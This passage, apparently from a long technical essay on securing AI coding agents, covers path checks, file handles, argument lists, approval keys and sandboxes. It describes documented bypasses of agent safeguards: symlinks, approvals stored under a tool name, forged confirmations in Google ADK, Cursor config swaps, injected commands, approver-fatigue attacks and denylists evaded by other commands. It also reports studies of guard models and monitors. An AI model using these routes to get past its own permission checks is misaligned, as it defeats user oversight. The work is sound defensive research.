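Resolving the paths in both the rule and the request is important because the rule's path may also contain a symbolic link. On macOS, for example, `/etc` is a symbolic link to `/private/etc`. Until version 2.1.268 of Claude Code, a deny rule written with `/etc` didn't apply to a request that used `/private/etc`.

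For each request, Claude Code checks both the path the model asked for and the path it resolves to. An allow rule must match both paths, while a deny rule applies if it matches either. A symbolic link therefore can't be used to extend a permission or get around a prohibition. The drawback is that a user who keeps part of a project behind a link also needs an allow rule for the location it points to.

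A rule that compares file names must treat capitalization the same way the disk does. Cursor's fix always ignores capitalization, which is safe for a list of protected files. But an allowlist that ignored capitalization could grant access to a different file on a disk where names are case-sensitive. A program can avoid this problem by comparing the ID numbers that the operating system assigns to files instead of their names.

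New files complicate the fourth step. The path of a file that does not exist yet can't be fully resolved, so a developer has to allow some ordinary requests whose paths fail to resolve. The usual solution is to resolve the parent folder, check it, and then allow only a plain file name to follow. Claude Code refuses the operation when it can't resolve a path for other reasons, such as links that form a loop.

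### Open once and act on the handle

A correct check can be out of date by the time the tool opens the file. If another process replaces a folder with a link after the check, the tool may open a different file from the one the guard approved. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use race. Neil notes that computers with several users are uncommon today, but that an attacker can still influence what is on the disk, for instance with an archive that unpacks a link. An agent gives attackers more opportunities because it runs build scripts and downloaded packages in the same folders that its file tools use.

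Checking the path again just before opening it makes the gap smaller without closing it. A handle closes it. When a program opens a file, the operating system returns a handle, a reference to the open file itself, and the reference stays with that file even if somebody renames it or changes its path. The method is then:

1. Open the allowed folder once and keep its handle.
2. Open the requested file relative to that handle, and have the operation fail if the path leads outside the folder.
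3. Do all reading and writing through the new file's handle, without using the path again.

Here too, the guard and the executor use the same result, as they do when a program parses a call once and runs what it parsed. Snyk's *Safe Path Handling* recommends this method because, after opening the file, "you never use the path again".

The second step needs help from the operating system. Linux has provided it since version 5.6 through a system call, which is a request from a program to the system's core. The manual page *openat2(2)* describes an option that makes the system reject any path that leaves the given folder while the path is being resolved. If something changes during resolution and the system can't be sure that a step to a parent folder stayed inside, it returns an error and the program may try again. Other options forbid all links or all crossings into other mounts. The manual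 advises against using these everywhere, because they would break programs for the many people who rely on links and mounts. FreeBSD, another Unix system, had an earlier version of the option with a bug that made it insecure, so it's better to use a well-tested implementation than to write one.

Go has offered such an implementation, `os.Root`, since version 1.24. It follows links that stay inside the folder and refuses those that lead out. It lets a path cross into another mount, because normally only an administrator can create one. On Unix, operations that change a file's permissions, owner or timestamps are still vulnerable to race conditions, according to the library's comments. In programs that run on the JavaScript platform Node.js, the library can't guarantee that paths stay inside the folder. Long paths also take noticeably longer to open.

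A handle to a folder keeps referring to that folder even if the folder is moved or renamed. If the user moves the calendar folder during a session and creates a new one in its place, the agent keeps its access to the old folder and has none to the new one. Most users would probably expect this, but a guard that still displays the original path would be showing them the wrong one.

Deny rules inside an allowed folder need an extra step. Opening a file relative to the project folder proves that the file is in the project, but it could still be one that a deny rule covers, such as the project's password file. The guard has to open the file without changing it, use the handle to identify it, and check it against the deny rules before reading anything.

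When Claude Code's file tools open an approved file, they confirm that its path still resolves to the approved location. The documentation doesn't specify whether they do this by examining the opened handle or by resolving the path a second time, and whether the check fully closes the gap depends on which method they use.

### Pass a list of arguments, not a line of text

For commands, the equivalent fix is to leave out the shell. The tool call contains a program and a list of arguments instead of one line of text. The guard checks the list, and the executor passes the same list to the operating system. Nothing splits the text into words or expands it, so the guard doesn't need to predict how a shell would.

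A flaw in OpenAI's coding agent Codex shows the risk of passing data through a shell. According to SC Media's *OpenAI fixes Codex flaw that could lead to GitHub token theft*, Codex used the name of a code branch without cleaning it first when preparing the environment for a task. Bash could then run part of a maliciously chosen name as a command. TechRadar's *'Not just development tools'* reports that OpenAI fixed this with stricter validation, tighter controls on access tokens, and shell escaping. Escaping adds marks that tell the shell to treat special characters as plain text. It works as long as the escaping code handles every character the shell treats as special. In an argument list, the branch name would have been one item, whatever characters it contained.

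A list doesn't determine which program will run if the call gives only a short name, because the operating system or a library still searches a set of folders for it. The guard should therefore find the program first and pass on its full location. Claude Code made a related change for Windows in November 2026. When it looks for programs it starts itself, such as `git`, it now skips network folders and folders given by a relative path.

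Programs also interpret their own arguments. A file name that begins with a hyphen may look like an option, so many programs accept a double hyphen to mark where the options end. On Windows, a program receives its arguments as a single string and splits it itself, so even a carefully built argument list passes through another parser.

The greater drawback is the loss of flexibility. Coding agents constantly join commands, repeat them in loops and send their output to files, and a list of arguments can't express any of that. A developer can provide separate tools with argument lists for common jobs, such as running the tests or committing a change, and keep the shell for everything else. Rules on the remaining shell text then mainly prevent accidents and reduce the number of prompts. The developer can restrict which files those commands can reach by running them in a sandbox, where the operating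 system checks each file as a program tries to open it.

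## Approvals attached to a name instead of an action

Many guards pass the harder decisions to a person. To avoid asking about every call, they store the person's answer and apply it to later calls. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual prompt in MCP clients as a choice between approving a call once and always allowing the tool.

The guard has to store the answer under some key. Write k(a) for the key that it computes from an action a, and S for the set of keys it has stored. It skips the prompt for a new action b when

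k(b) ∈ S.

Approving one action also permits every other action with the same approval key. If the key is the tool's name, one approval covers all the arguments the tool accepts. If the key combines the server, the tool, the tool's definition and the arguments, the approval covers only repetitions of the same call.

A user may want one approval to cover many calls. Someone who clicks "Always Allow" for a tool that lists calendar events has knowingly permitted a class of calls, and if that class turns out to be too wide, the problem is a loose rule. The approval fails as a restriction when the prompt shows one action but the guard stores permission for many, or when the action changes but the key under which the guard stored the approval stays the same.

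### One approved command and all the later ones

Before running a risky tool call, PraisonAI, an open-source framework for building agents, showed the user the tool's name, risk level and arguments and asked whether to execute "this" tool. It then recorded the approval under the tool's name alone. According to OSV's *GHSA-ffp3-3562-8cv3* (2026), approving one shell command let every later shell command run without a prompt until the agent finished. The code included a function for clearing stored approvals, but the part that ran the tools never called it. Each command also received a copy of the program's environment variables, which often contain access keys for other services, so an injected instruction could have used a later command to steal those keys. NVD's *CVE-2026-56074* (2026) rates the flaw's severity 6.8 out of 10.

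The advisory recommends either asking for approval every time or storing a digest of the tool's name and arguments together. Its sample code stores the digest only for tools rated critical and uses the name alone as the key for all others. The advisory also recommends removing variables that look like secrets before a command starts.

In July, NVD's *CVE-2026-60087* (2026) reported that PraisonAI still stored approvals by tool name alone, so one approval could cover later file writes with arguments nobody had reviewed. Perhaps the developers had followed the sample code and file writing had a lower rating than shell commands. Version 1.6.78 fixed this second flaw. NVD lists 1.5.128 as the version that fixed the first, while OSV lists 4.5.128, but users need at least 1.6.78 in any case.

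### A configuration entry that changed after approval

Each entry in Cursor's MCP configuration file contains a server's name and the command that starts it. Cursor asked the user to approve a new entry before using it. Check Point Research found that Cursor attached the approval to the entry's name and never checked whether the command or its arguments had changed since.

The user's decision could be sound when they made it. But teams often keep this file in a shared code repository, where a colleague, or an intruder with a colleague's access, could edit the entry. Each time the user opened the project, Cursor would then run the new command without asking. According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-54136* (2025), versions up to 1.2.4 had the flaw.

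Since version 1.3, released in late July 2025, Cursor has prompted for approval whenever an entry changes, as The Hacker News' *Cursor AI Code Editor Vulnerability* (2025) reports. Even an added space triggers a new prompt, according to Cyber Security News. A space between two JSON fields has no effect on what runs, so Cursor could avoid some of these prompts by comparing entries in canonical form. Comparing the exact text is simpler, and its mistakes cause an unnecessary prompt rather than a break-in. The approval still covers only the entry's text, not the contents of the program that the entry starts.

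### Tools that describe themselves

OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, has a client for ACP, a protocol that connects agents with code editors and other programs. Before version 2026.2.23, this client automatically approved tool calls that seemed only to read data. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-32898*, the client relied on a `kind` label that came with the call and on loose matching of the tool's name. A tool with a false label, or one from elsewhere whose name resembled a reading tool's, could therefore run without a person's approval.

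GCVE's *GHSA-7jx5-9fjg-hp4m* (2026) describes the fix. Automatic approval now requires the identifier of one of OpenClaw's own core tools, and the `kind` label no longer counts. OpenClaw also validates tool names more strictly and approves reads automatically only if the resolved path is inside the working folder. The folder restriction matters even for a tool that really is read-only, because it could still read a private file.

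Under MCP, clients should distrust labels from untrusted servers. This rule protects against the same mistake, because a client usually can't check a tool's label or description against the server's code, which may be running on somebody else's computer. If a guard allows a tool to run because it is labeled read-only, the tool's developer has in effect granted the permission.

A server can also change its tools' definitions during a session. A tool the user has approved may keep its name but have a different description, new arguments or a more reassuring label. If the client identifies approvals only by server and tool name, the old approval will cover the new definition, much as Cursor's covered the new command. If the client also stores a digest of the definition as part of the approval's key, it will ask again when the definition changes.

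But a server's operator can change what a tool does without changing its definition, so the digest still matches. For remote servers, approving a tool always means trusting the operator to some extent, however specific the key is.

### Confirmations without a matching request

Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), a toolkit for building agents, can pause before a tool runs and wait for a confirmation, which it reads from the session's event history. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-18236*, ADK did not check that the tool belonged to the agent, that the tool required confirmation, or that the confirmed arguments matched the original call in the history. An attacker able to add events to the history could therefore forge a confirmation and run a tool without authorization. This differs from the PraisonAI and Cursor cases, in which a real approval covered too much.

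OSV's *CVE-2026-18236* (2026) lists a severity of 9.3, which seems high for a flaw that requires write access to the session history. The score is meant for flaws that an attacker can exploit over the network with no privileges and no special conditions. Action1's *CVE-2026-18236* reports that Google's update strengthened the validation of confirmations.

Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, tested ADK 2.12.0 as part of an audit of ten agent toolkits. They sent ADK five mismatched confirmations through its normal interface, and it rejected all of them. A program with write access to ADK's session database could still change the arguments after approval, so they rated the protection as partial.

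This property could be measured in eight approval mechanisms, of which three passed and four failed. Among those that passed, the OpenAI Agents SDK ties each call's identifier to one exact set of arguments, AutoGen runs the same code it showed the approver, and MCP's Python library keeps the arguments on the server while the user answers. Among those that failed, LangGraph and Agno used whatever arguments were in the saved state when the run resumed, Pydantic AI took them from a message history supplied by the caller, and CrewAI let later code alter arguments that earlier code had approved. In five toolkits, restoring an earlier saved state let the same call run twice on one approval.

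By default, a pause for approval often doesn't guarantee that the approved call is the one that runs. The audit covers each toolkit's documented approval feature. A careful developer can close several of these gaps, for example by letting only a trusted service resume a paused run.

### Consent integrity

*What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) calls the missing property "consent integrity." The idea comes from digital signatures, where a signer should see exactly what the signature covers. Hardware wallets for digital currency do this by sending the transaction from a secure chip straight to a small screen, so infected software on the computer can't alter what the owner sees.

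This is harder with agents because the agent usually writes the description that the person reads, and the agent may be compromised. The action itself may also be a low-level command that means little to that person, so someone has to translate it.

A system has consent integrity if it meets four conditions for every consequential action A:

1. The person sees a description R(A) that a trusted program, the mediator, computes from A itself and not from the agent's account of it.
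2. R(A) includes the facts that matter for security, such as network destinations, reads of passwords, irreversible deletions and writes outside the working folder.
3. The description and the answer travel over a channel that the agent can't write on, cover up or answer.
4. No other action A′ ≠ A runs under the consent given for R(A).

PraisonAI, Cursor and ADK all violated the fourth condition. A mediator can meet it by storing a digest of the exact action with the approval and checking the action against that digest before anything runs.

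The second condition can't be fully met, because no program can work out the effects of every command. Weng therefore weakens it so that the mediator may report that it can't explain an action, but must never present such an action as safe. The aim is to prevent silent approval bypasses, in which a dangerous action runs without the mediator either showing the danger or flagging that it couldn't inspect the action.

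Weng's prototype, about 500 lines of Python, analyses commands, writes the descriptions and binds approvals to actions. Weng assumes that every action passes through the mediator and that the display is trustworthy, but the prototype does not ensure either. In three tests, the action was swapped after approval, and the prototype refused the substitute each time. Weng acknowledges that any correct comparison of digests would have done the same.

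The harder tests covered the descriptions. Weng wrote 22 malicious cases. An approver relying on the agent's own account accepted all of them, while the prototype explained 17 and flagged the other five as uninspectable. But an earlier version had also scored perfectly on Weng's own cases while missing common misuses of trusted programs. Weng therefore derived 1,330 commands from GTFOBins, a public catalogue of ways to misuse ordinary Unix programs. The prototype flagged 90.0% of them and let the other 133 run without a prompt, all through programs on its list of trusted tools. Of those 133, 85 only wrote to scratch folders, and Weng counts 21 as real gaps in the analysis.

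To measure how often the prototype would prompt during normal use, Weng ran it on 28,798 examples from tldr-pages, a community collection of command examples. It would have prompted for 95.9% of them. It marked 87.0% as uninspectable, nearly always because the program wasn't on the trusted list.

Among the GTFOBins commands, the prototype identified a specific danger in 405 cases (30%) and marked another 792 (60%) as uninspectable. So it gave the "uninspectable" warning to ordinary commands more often than to misuses. The two collections contain different programs, which may explain much of the gap, but a person learns very little from that warning. A warning that names a specific danger is more informative, since only about 9% of the ordinary commands caused a prompt for that reason alone.

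Lengthening the trusted list reduces the prompts but lets more misuse through. Weng concludes that a mediator that only inspects commands from outside can adjust this trade-off but can't eliminate it.

### Binding an approval to its effect

Kodathala and colleagues built a more complete system, including the trusted display. By their criterion, an approval protects an action only if a compromised agent can't produce the approval and the approval is bound to the exact action that runs. They take the second condition from European payment rules, which require the code that authorizes an online payment to be valid only for the amount and payee the customer saw.

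Their system, ASU, works as follows:

1. The agent sends its tool call to a gateway on a separate machine.
2. The gateway converts the call into a canonical record containing the tool, the arguments, everyone and everything it affects, the session and an expiry time. It then computes a digest of the record.
3. A policy allows the call, denies it or requires approval. If it requires approval, the gateway keeps the record and gives the agent only an identifier.
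4. The user opens a page on a phone, where the gateway shows a card that it has written from the record.
5. If the user approves, the phone signs a message with a passkey, a cryptographic key held on the device. The message contains the digest, the identifier and a random number that the gateway uses only once.
6. The agent repeats its request with the identifier. The gateway marks the approval as used and runs the record it stored in step 3.

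The last step applies the principle of parsing a call once and running the result. If the agent resends the arguments and they differ from the record, the gateway rejects the call.

The team checked the design with Tamarin, a program that searches a model of a protocol for attacks or proves that none exist in the model. Tamarin proved that any action run under an approval is one the user approved, given three assumptions: the user decides from the gateway's part of the card, only the phone's owner can register the first passkey, and the page shows the same action it asks the phone to sign. When the team dropped any one of these assumptions, Tamarin found an attack.

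The team built the competing designs as settings of the same gateway, each lacking particular protections. They ran 27,108 scripted trials in which simulated approvers faced a compromised agent. They also replayed 609 pairs of user and injected tasks from AgentDojo, a prompt injection benchmark. When the approval didn't name the action, four attacks made after approval succeeded every time. The full design stopped all four, consistent with the proof.

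Binding can't help if the user approves the wrong action. In the AgentDojo runs where the agent lied about what it was doing, attacks succeeded 54% of the time when the agent wrote the card and 3% when the gateway wrote it. The attacks in that 3% used actions that the policy allowed without asking. These figures are for a simulated approver that compares the card with the task perfectly, which no person does. When the simulated approver instead believed the agent's explanation whenever it was visible, attacks still succeeded 54% of the time, even with the gateway's card. Removing the explanation from the card reduced this to 5%.

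The phone added no measurable protection over a trusted prompt on the agent's own computer, because none of the experiments tampered with that computer's display. Kodathala and colleagues think a second device is worthwhile when the agent's computer might be compromised or when someone will later need proof of who approved what.

### What the approver has to see

The digest identifies the action, but the person decides from the screen. Suppose that two different actions a and b produce the same description:

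R(a) = R(b).

If the descriptions of two actions look the same, a person's approval doesn't show which action they wanted, and the digest will bind the approval to whichever one the agent submitted. Different actions therefore need visibly different descriptions, just as different tools need different names.

MCP's elicitation feature lets a server ask the user a question through the client. Kodathala and colleagues found that MCP's Python library passed on the server's wording unchanged, and that two payments of different amounts to different accounts produced identical questions. Both payments went through after the user accepted. MCP's specification already directs sensitive questions to a separate mode that keeps them away from the client.

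The UT Austin course slides recommend that a description include "targets, values, timing, content identity, and preconditions". In their example, an agent publishes a make-up quiz, and the approver sees the course, the quiz, the student, the opening and closing times, a digest of the questions, and the preconditions that the quiz is unpublished and nobody has attempted it. The digest guarantees that the questions won't change after approval, but the approver can't read the questions from it and also needs to see the questions themselves.

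ASU's cards follow similar rules. They list every recipient in the title, put values in quotation marks with their types, and make invisible characters visible. They show the agent's argument names in a separate section, so those names can't imitate the gateway's own labels. They also warn about any code inside a command and collapse the agent's explanation under a label marking it as untrusted. When the card showed only the payee and the amount, a simulated approver that sometimes overlooked details let through 20% of attacks, compared with 6% for the full card.

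Kodathala and colleagues also had 15 language models act as approvers, since some products already use models for this. Each judged 23 harmful requests and 11 harmless ones. In one harmful case, the user had asked the agent to email a report to their boss, and the agent's email also had a hidden recipient. All 15 models approved the email when they read the agent's description and refused it when they read the gateway's card. Overall, the models refused 30% of the harmful requests when shown the description and 98% when shown the card.

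With the card, they also refused 16% of the harmless requests. Most of these refusals cited placeholder text that the test materials contained in place of a real message. Without those refusals, the rate would have been about 2%.

A model reads the whole card every time, but people often don't. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) compared people's decisions when they used a review screen organized around an action's consequences and when they used a log containing the same evidence. With the screen, people made fewer unsafe approvals, understood more and decided faster, although the study was too small to be sure of the difference in approvals.

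Even when a user approves an exact, clearly displayed call, its effect can change before the agent runs it. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* calls this stale consent. For example, if a user approves an email to a mailing list and somebody joins the list before the agent sends it, the email reaches an extra person even though the arguments are the same. Recording the list's members as a precondition and checking them just before sending would catch the change, which is a reason for approvals to include preconditions as well as arguments.

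### More prompts and less attention

One objection to narrower approvals is that they produce more prompts, and people who see many prompts stop reading them. Anthropic's test of Claude Code's prompts supports this objection. Testers refused a clearly dangerous command about 17% of the time early in a session, but only about 5% of the time later on.

A more specific key would turn a dangerous call that would have run silently into a prompt. If those refusal rates held elsewhere, users would refuse the call between one time in twenty and one time in six. That is a weak defence, and each additional prompt probably makes it weaker. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of how developers supervise coding agents, proposes as a hypothesis for future work that developers review requests less closely as the number in a session grows.

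Kodathala and colleagues simulated the trade-off, assuming that each prompt makes the next approval more likely. Attacks succeeded in 35% of sessions when the gateway asked for approval of everything, 62% when it never asked, and 31% when it asked only about amounts and new payees. The ranking changed with the assumed rate of this fatigue, so the simulation can't establish which policy is best.

How often a guard prompts the user and how precisely it records the answer are separate choices. A guard can allow harmless calls by policy, such as reads inside the working folder, and request approval of the exact action for everything else. ASU averaged 0.75 prompts per task on ordinary AgentDojo tasks. By contrast, the prompts that PraisonAI skipped were for shell commands, which it had rated as critical.

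Users can also approve a class of actions whose limits they can see. ASU's "allow similar" option fixes every argument at its approved value except those with a stated limit, such as an amount up to a maximum. It always fixes the recipient, account and file path, and it expires after a set time or number of uses. Whether the option improves security depends on how the approver reviews requests. When a simulated approver sometimes missed a changed recipient, 20% of such attacks succeeded without the option and none did with it, because the gateway rejected the new recipient. With an approver that accepted 30% of approval cards unread, the option raised the attack success rate from 30% to 70%, because one unread approval also covered later calls.

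People seem to prefer limited permissions. In a study by Li and colleagues, the 16 participants adopted permissions with a defined scope 3.5 times as often as permission for a whole tool. The sample is small, and people who adopt a limited permission may still choose its limits badly.

A model can do much of the routine reviewing without getting tired, as Claude Code's auto mode does. But its approvals, like a person's, need to be tied to the exact call, because otherwise it may approve one call while another runs.

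An attacker who controls the agent can also tire out the approver on purpose by sending requests until one is approved. Kodathala and colleagues could check seven mechanisms for a limit on the number of requests within a run, and none had one. ASU has such a limit and locks the agent out after three refusals, but this attack still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time with a simulated human approver.

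*From Delegation to Action Approval* suggests using checkpoints and rollback for other actions as well as code, so that developers can undo mistakes and don't have to catch every problem before approving an action. This works well for edited files but badly for sent emails or payments, which is a good reason to reserve approval prompts for actions that are hard to undo.

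## One effect reachable by many actions

A guard can identify an action exactly and still fail to prevent the outcome the user wanted to avoid. A user who puts `delete_event` on a denylist wants the events to stay on the calendar. If the agent also has a shell, it may be able to delete an event by running a short script that contacts the calendar service, and the script need not contain the name `delete_event`. The event is then deleted even though the guard read the script correctly and the executor ran exactly what the guard read.

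In the notation used for web filters, G(x) = E(x) here, so no two programs have read the input differently. The rule itself falls short of its purpose. Let F be the set of all actions that have the unwanted effect, and D the set of actions that the denylist matches. The rule achieves its purpose only if

F ⊆ D,

which means that every action with the effect is on the list. Exact naming settles whether a given action belongs to D, but it doesn't help anyone find the members of F that are missing. For a calendar server with six tools, a person can read the declarations and pick out the ones that remove events. A shell or a code interpreter accepts any program. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it will delete an event, because a program could start with some other computation and delete the event only if that computation ever finishes.

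### Correct matching against an incomplete list

Chen and Lin (2026), in *One Goal, Many Commands*, measured how often denylists for shell commands have this gap. They collected 1,709 denylists with 13,332 rules from public GitHub projects that use Claude Code, Codex or OpenCode, and examined seven file operations, including reading, writing and deleting. They assumed that a list was meant to prevent an operation if it blocked at least one command that performs it. They then checked whether any other command on a standard Linux installation could still perform the operation. Depending on the operation, 69.0% to 98.6% of the lists that targeted it did not fully block it.

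Chen and Lin assumed that every rule matches exactly the commands it describes, so better matching would not improve these figures. A rule tests the text of a command, but the operation happens on the machine when the command runs. Two commands with no text in common can do the same thing to the same file. If only one of them is on the deny list, a flawless matcher correctly finds that the other is not listed and lets it through.

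A list needs 180 more commands on average, and up to 603, to block every operation it targets. Lists that target the reading of certain files need 217 more on average just to block that reading. The overall average is lower presumably because many lists don't target reading at all. Many of the missing commands also have ordinary uses. Commands that can perform several of the seven operations got past a median of 664 lists, compared with 281 for commands that perform only one. Chen and Lin infer that the people who write the lists deliberately leave versatile commands off to keep them available for harmless work. If so, a complete list would block much of what the agent is for, and it would become incomplete again when someone installed another program.

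The assumption about what authors wanted probably inflates the percentages somewhat, since some may have meant to stop only the usual form of a command. But the search can't have found every command, and it left out network effects.

### The same call written as code

A guard that is itself a model doesn't need a list, since it can in principle recognize a deletion however the agent writes it. *ToolRosetta* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) tested part of this ability by checking whether a guard's verdict on an action stays the same when the agent writes the action differently. Developers train and test such guards mostly on structured JSON calls, but coding agents send most of their actions as text to one or two general tools that run Python or shell commands.

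The main test used 1,938 steps from two collections of agent tasks, AgentDojo, where the harmful instruction comes from injected text, and AgentHarm, where the user's own request is harmful. Each step contains the user's request, the history so far, the agent's stated reason, the proposed call, and a label marking the call as safe or unsafe. A program rewrote only the call, once as a Python function call and once as a shell command, keeping the same tool name and arguments. It then parsed each rewrite and kept only those that yielded exactly the original call, which all of them did. Because the action was unchanged, its label still applied, and no human or model had to judge the steps again.

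A verdict could still change for two reasons other than the rewriting of the action. Models that run on a provider's servers don't always answer the same question the same way, and the Python version requires an extra tool definition in the prompt. Demirkiran and Ernstberger measured both effects with placebos. One placebo added a single space after the action, and the other added the tool definition but left the action unchanged. They counted only changes beyond those seen with the matching placebo as an effect of the rewriting.

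The evaluation covered eleven guards, including five built specifically to judge agents. The table shows how those five and two general-purpose models performed on AgentDojo, where 868 steps were safe and 352 were unsafe.

| Guard | Safe steps blocked, JSON form | Change in shell form | Unsafe steps newly missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safiron | 16% | +47.1 points | 3 |
| AgentDoG | 63% | +29.8 points | 0 |
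| ShieldAgent | 40% | +26.8 points | 0 |
| TS-Guard | 8% | +21.2 points | 3 |
| StepGuard | 4% | +0.3 points | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8% | +2.5 points | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0.0 points | 0 |

Four of the five specialized guards wrongly blocked safe actions 21 to 47 percentage points more often when the actions were in shell form. The error rates of the frontier models, Claude and Gemini, changed by at most 3.4 points on either collection. The Python form had a smaller effect, 5.3 points for TS-Guard, so the presence of a code-running tool alone doesn't explain the change. On a third benchmark, which Demirkiran and Ernstberger call TS-Guard's home benchmark, the shell form raised that guard's false-alarm rate by 37.8 points.

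Nearly all of the damage is false alarms. The four guards let through at most three unsafe AgentDojo steps that they had previously caught, and three of the guards caught more unsafe steps. Safiron, which had caught only 31% of the unsafe steps in JSON form, caught 34.9 percentage points more in code form. The study therefore shows that the guards get worse at telling safe actions from unsafe ones when calls are written as code, but not that attackers can get past them this way. TS-Guard's balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on safe and on unsafe steps, fell from 0.903 to 0.829. AgentDoG would block more than nine in ten safe actions, and few users would leave such a guard on.

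Many of the guards also relied on the agent's stated reason. Without it, AgentDoG blocked 11.9 percentage points more of the safe AgentDojo steps, while Claude blocked 3.2 points fewer because the reason often repeated the injected instruction. On AgentHarm, removing the reason did not affect Gemini when it could see the user's request, but reduced the share of harmful calls it caught by 4.4 points when it could not.

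A forty-line parser in front of the guard completely removed the effect of the rewriting. It reduced the different spellings to a canonical form by turning the shell or Python text back into the original JSON call, so the guard received its original input and gave its original verdict. This had to work because each rewritten text contained exactly one call with fixed values. Demirkiran and Ernstberger don't offer the parser as a defence against arbitrary code, in which loops and variables may leave no single call to restore. They also tried only one style of each form and ran each guard once. They tested five specialized guards, which is too few to explain why StepGuard held up and the other four did not.

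The rewritten commands kept the original tool's name, so a guard could still identify the action it was checking, such as a hotel reservation. ToolRosetta doesn't test the harder question of how well the guards recognize a reservation that a script makes in some other way.

### Rules about effects

A rule can refer to an effect directly if some program works out each call's effect before the rule applies. Xiong, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *SecureGARD*, translate every tool call into a record of its action class (such as sending a file), its effects, the roles of its arguments and the context of the task. Two email tools with different names then fall under the same rules. The rules state which facts an action requires, which it makes true or false, and which it can check. Let M be the set of facts that the action requires but that nobody has verified yet. The decision is

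- forbidden, if the action goes beyond what the user's request authorizes;
- waiting, if it stays within the request but M is not empty;
- ready, if M is empty.

In one example, a user asks the agent to send a payroll file to Dora, and an injected email gives a false address for her and describes it as verified. Sending a file requires a verified recipient, and a claim in an email doesn't count as verification, so the call is put on hold. When the agent looks up Dora in the contacts, it finds a different address, and the call is forbidden. A rule that simply allowed the email tool would have let the agent send the file to the attacker.

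With SecureGARD, the attack success rate was 0% on three benchmarks with each of two models. But SecureGARD also lowered the share of tasks that Qwen3.8-Flash completed when there was no attack, from 87.3% to 61.4% on AgentDojo and from 73.3% to 26.7% on AgentDyn, a benchmark with changing environments and unfamiliar tools.

The effect rules provided only a small part of the protection. Xiong and colleagues traced 477 attacked AgentDojo runs with GPT-4o-mini. In 421 of them, a separate step for handling untrusted content had already altered what the agent read. The agent proposed an action that served the attack in only 38 runs. The rules rejected or delayed such an action in 13 runs, and one was executed in 26, though none achieved the attacker's goal. When the team removed the reasoning about facts, attacks succeeded 0.21% of the time, and removing the rule that ties actions to the user's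 goal raised this to 1.7%. This is some evidence for effect rules, but much weaker evidence than the headline figure appears to be.

SecureGARD also has an easier task than a shell guard would. AgentDojo's tools handle things like bank accounts, travel and Slack messages, so a tool's definition already indicates most of its effect. The hard part of guarding a shell is working out each command's action class.

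*ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) examines what a tool does instead of relying on its definition. It runs each tool in a controlled environment, records its system calls and visible effects, and analyses its source code if available. It turns the results into facts such as "this tool accesses the network", and a logic program applies rules to them. The paper tests this on eight ordinary tools and eight malicious variants with the same descriptions. Using the descriptions alone, the rules classified 50% of the tools correctly, no better than guessing. Accuracy rose to 81% with system calls and 88% with observed effects. Adding the source code lowered it to 81%, because the analysis found powerful abilities in legitimate tools.

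The rules then rejected legitimate tools, including a terminal controller that was correctly identified as able to run other programs, execute code and capture the screen. The only accurate summary of a general tool's effects is that it can do nearly anything, and a rule based on that summary has to accept or reject the whole tool. Even at the 88% level, all eight ordinary tools received restrictions.

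ToolGuardian also checks each call against the task at hand, and its rules for doing so classified all 20 test scenarios correctly. Ravindran and Deochake designed the scenarios together with the rules, and they acknowledge that the result mainly confirms that the program does what they specified. The tests with some rules removed are more informative. Without the rules about combinations, a conventional version of the program still classified every individual call correctly but allowed four harmful sequences out of eight workflows.

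### Narrow tools in place of a shell

A developer can also avoid the problem by giving the agent narrow tools instead of a general one. Brooker (2026) argues for putting agents in a box, an exact layer of control outside the agent that limits which tools it can call and what it can do with them. Such a layer can check calls to narrow tools more reliably. Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026) explain in *Flowsh* that a tool that sends an email or creates a calendar event has a clear meaning, so a guard can decide whether a call is safe before it runs, which it can't reliably do for a shell command.

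If the calendar agent has only `list_events` and `create_event`, nobody needs to forbid deletion. The set F is empty for these tools, provided the server implements them as described. The tools' arguments still need checking, but each has a known type and purpose.

Narrow tools can be harmful in combination. In one of ToolGuardian's cases, the agent has one tool that queries a database and another that updates a project page on GitHub. Both tools pass inspection, and each call fits its own task. But by using one after the other, the agent can publish database records on an outside service. A guard that checks calls one at a time would miss this, even if it named each call precisely.

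The other drawback is that the developer has to know in advance what the agent will need. The comparison in SecureGARD included Tool Filter, a defence that restricts the tools available to the agent. On AgentDojo, it lowered the share of tasks that GPT-4o-mini completed only from 67.4% to 59.5%. On AgentDyn, the share fell from 46.7% to 6.7% with GPT-4o-mini and from 73.3% to zero with Qwen3.8-Flash. A well-designed set of tools might do better than Tool Filter, which selects from existing ones, but programming in particular involves many small jobs that nobody has written a tool for.

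One compromise is to leave the shell general and restrict only the requests that leave the agent's environment. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes how Claude Code on the web does this for Git, the program that developers use to share code. The agent can run Git inside its isolated environment, but only with a limited credential that works on an intermediate server. That server checks each Git request, for instance to confirm that it pushes code only to the permitted branch, then adds the real credential and forwards the request to GitHub. Every request has to pass the same check, whichever program or script produced it.

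### Sandboxes that ignore names

A sandbox applies this idea to everything a command does. It checks file access and network connections, whatever the program is called, and does the same for any programs the command starts. Rules about tool calls can't do this because, according to the UT Austin slides, they don't govern the processes that tools start. Anthropic says that, by default, commands in Claude Code's sandbox can write only to the working folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added, and that the first use of a new network domain requires approval.

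With the sandbox, a user who wants to protect the files outside a project needs one rule about a folder instead of rules for the 217 missing commands. *ActPlane* (2026), which enforces rules inside the operating system, resolved 2.0 to 3.2 times as many policy violations as the alternatives tested, which included matching patterns against tool calls. It slowed agents' work by 1.9%. One of the alternatives also worked inside the operating system but gave the agent no feedback, so wider coverage can't fully explain the improvement.

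Choosing the limits is difficult. *Permission Denied* (2026) proposes a framework for measuring how much they hinder coding agents, with network access, files and privileges each open, restricted or locked. Kim and colleagues measured both how much the limits hinder agents and how well they protect against attacks. They ran 17 office tasks and 89 command-line tasks three times each with GPT-6.2 Sol under several sandboxes. For the security tests, they assumed the worst case, in which an attacker takes full control of the model's output as soon as the model reads the injected text. The table shows the results when nobody was available to approve anything.

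| Protection | Office tasks completed | Command-line tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
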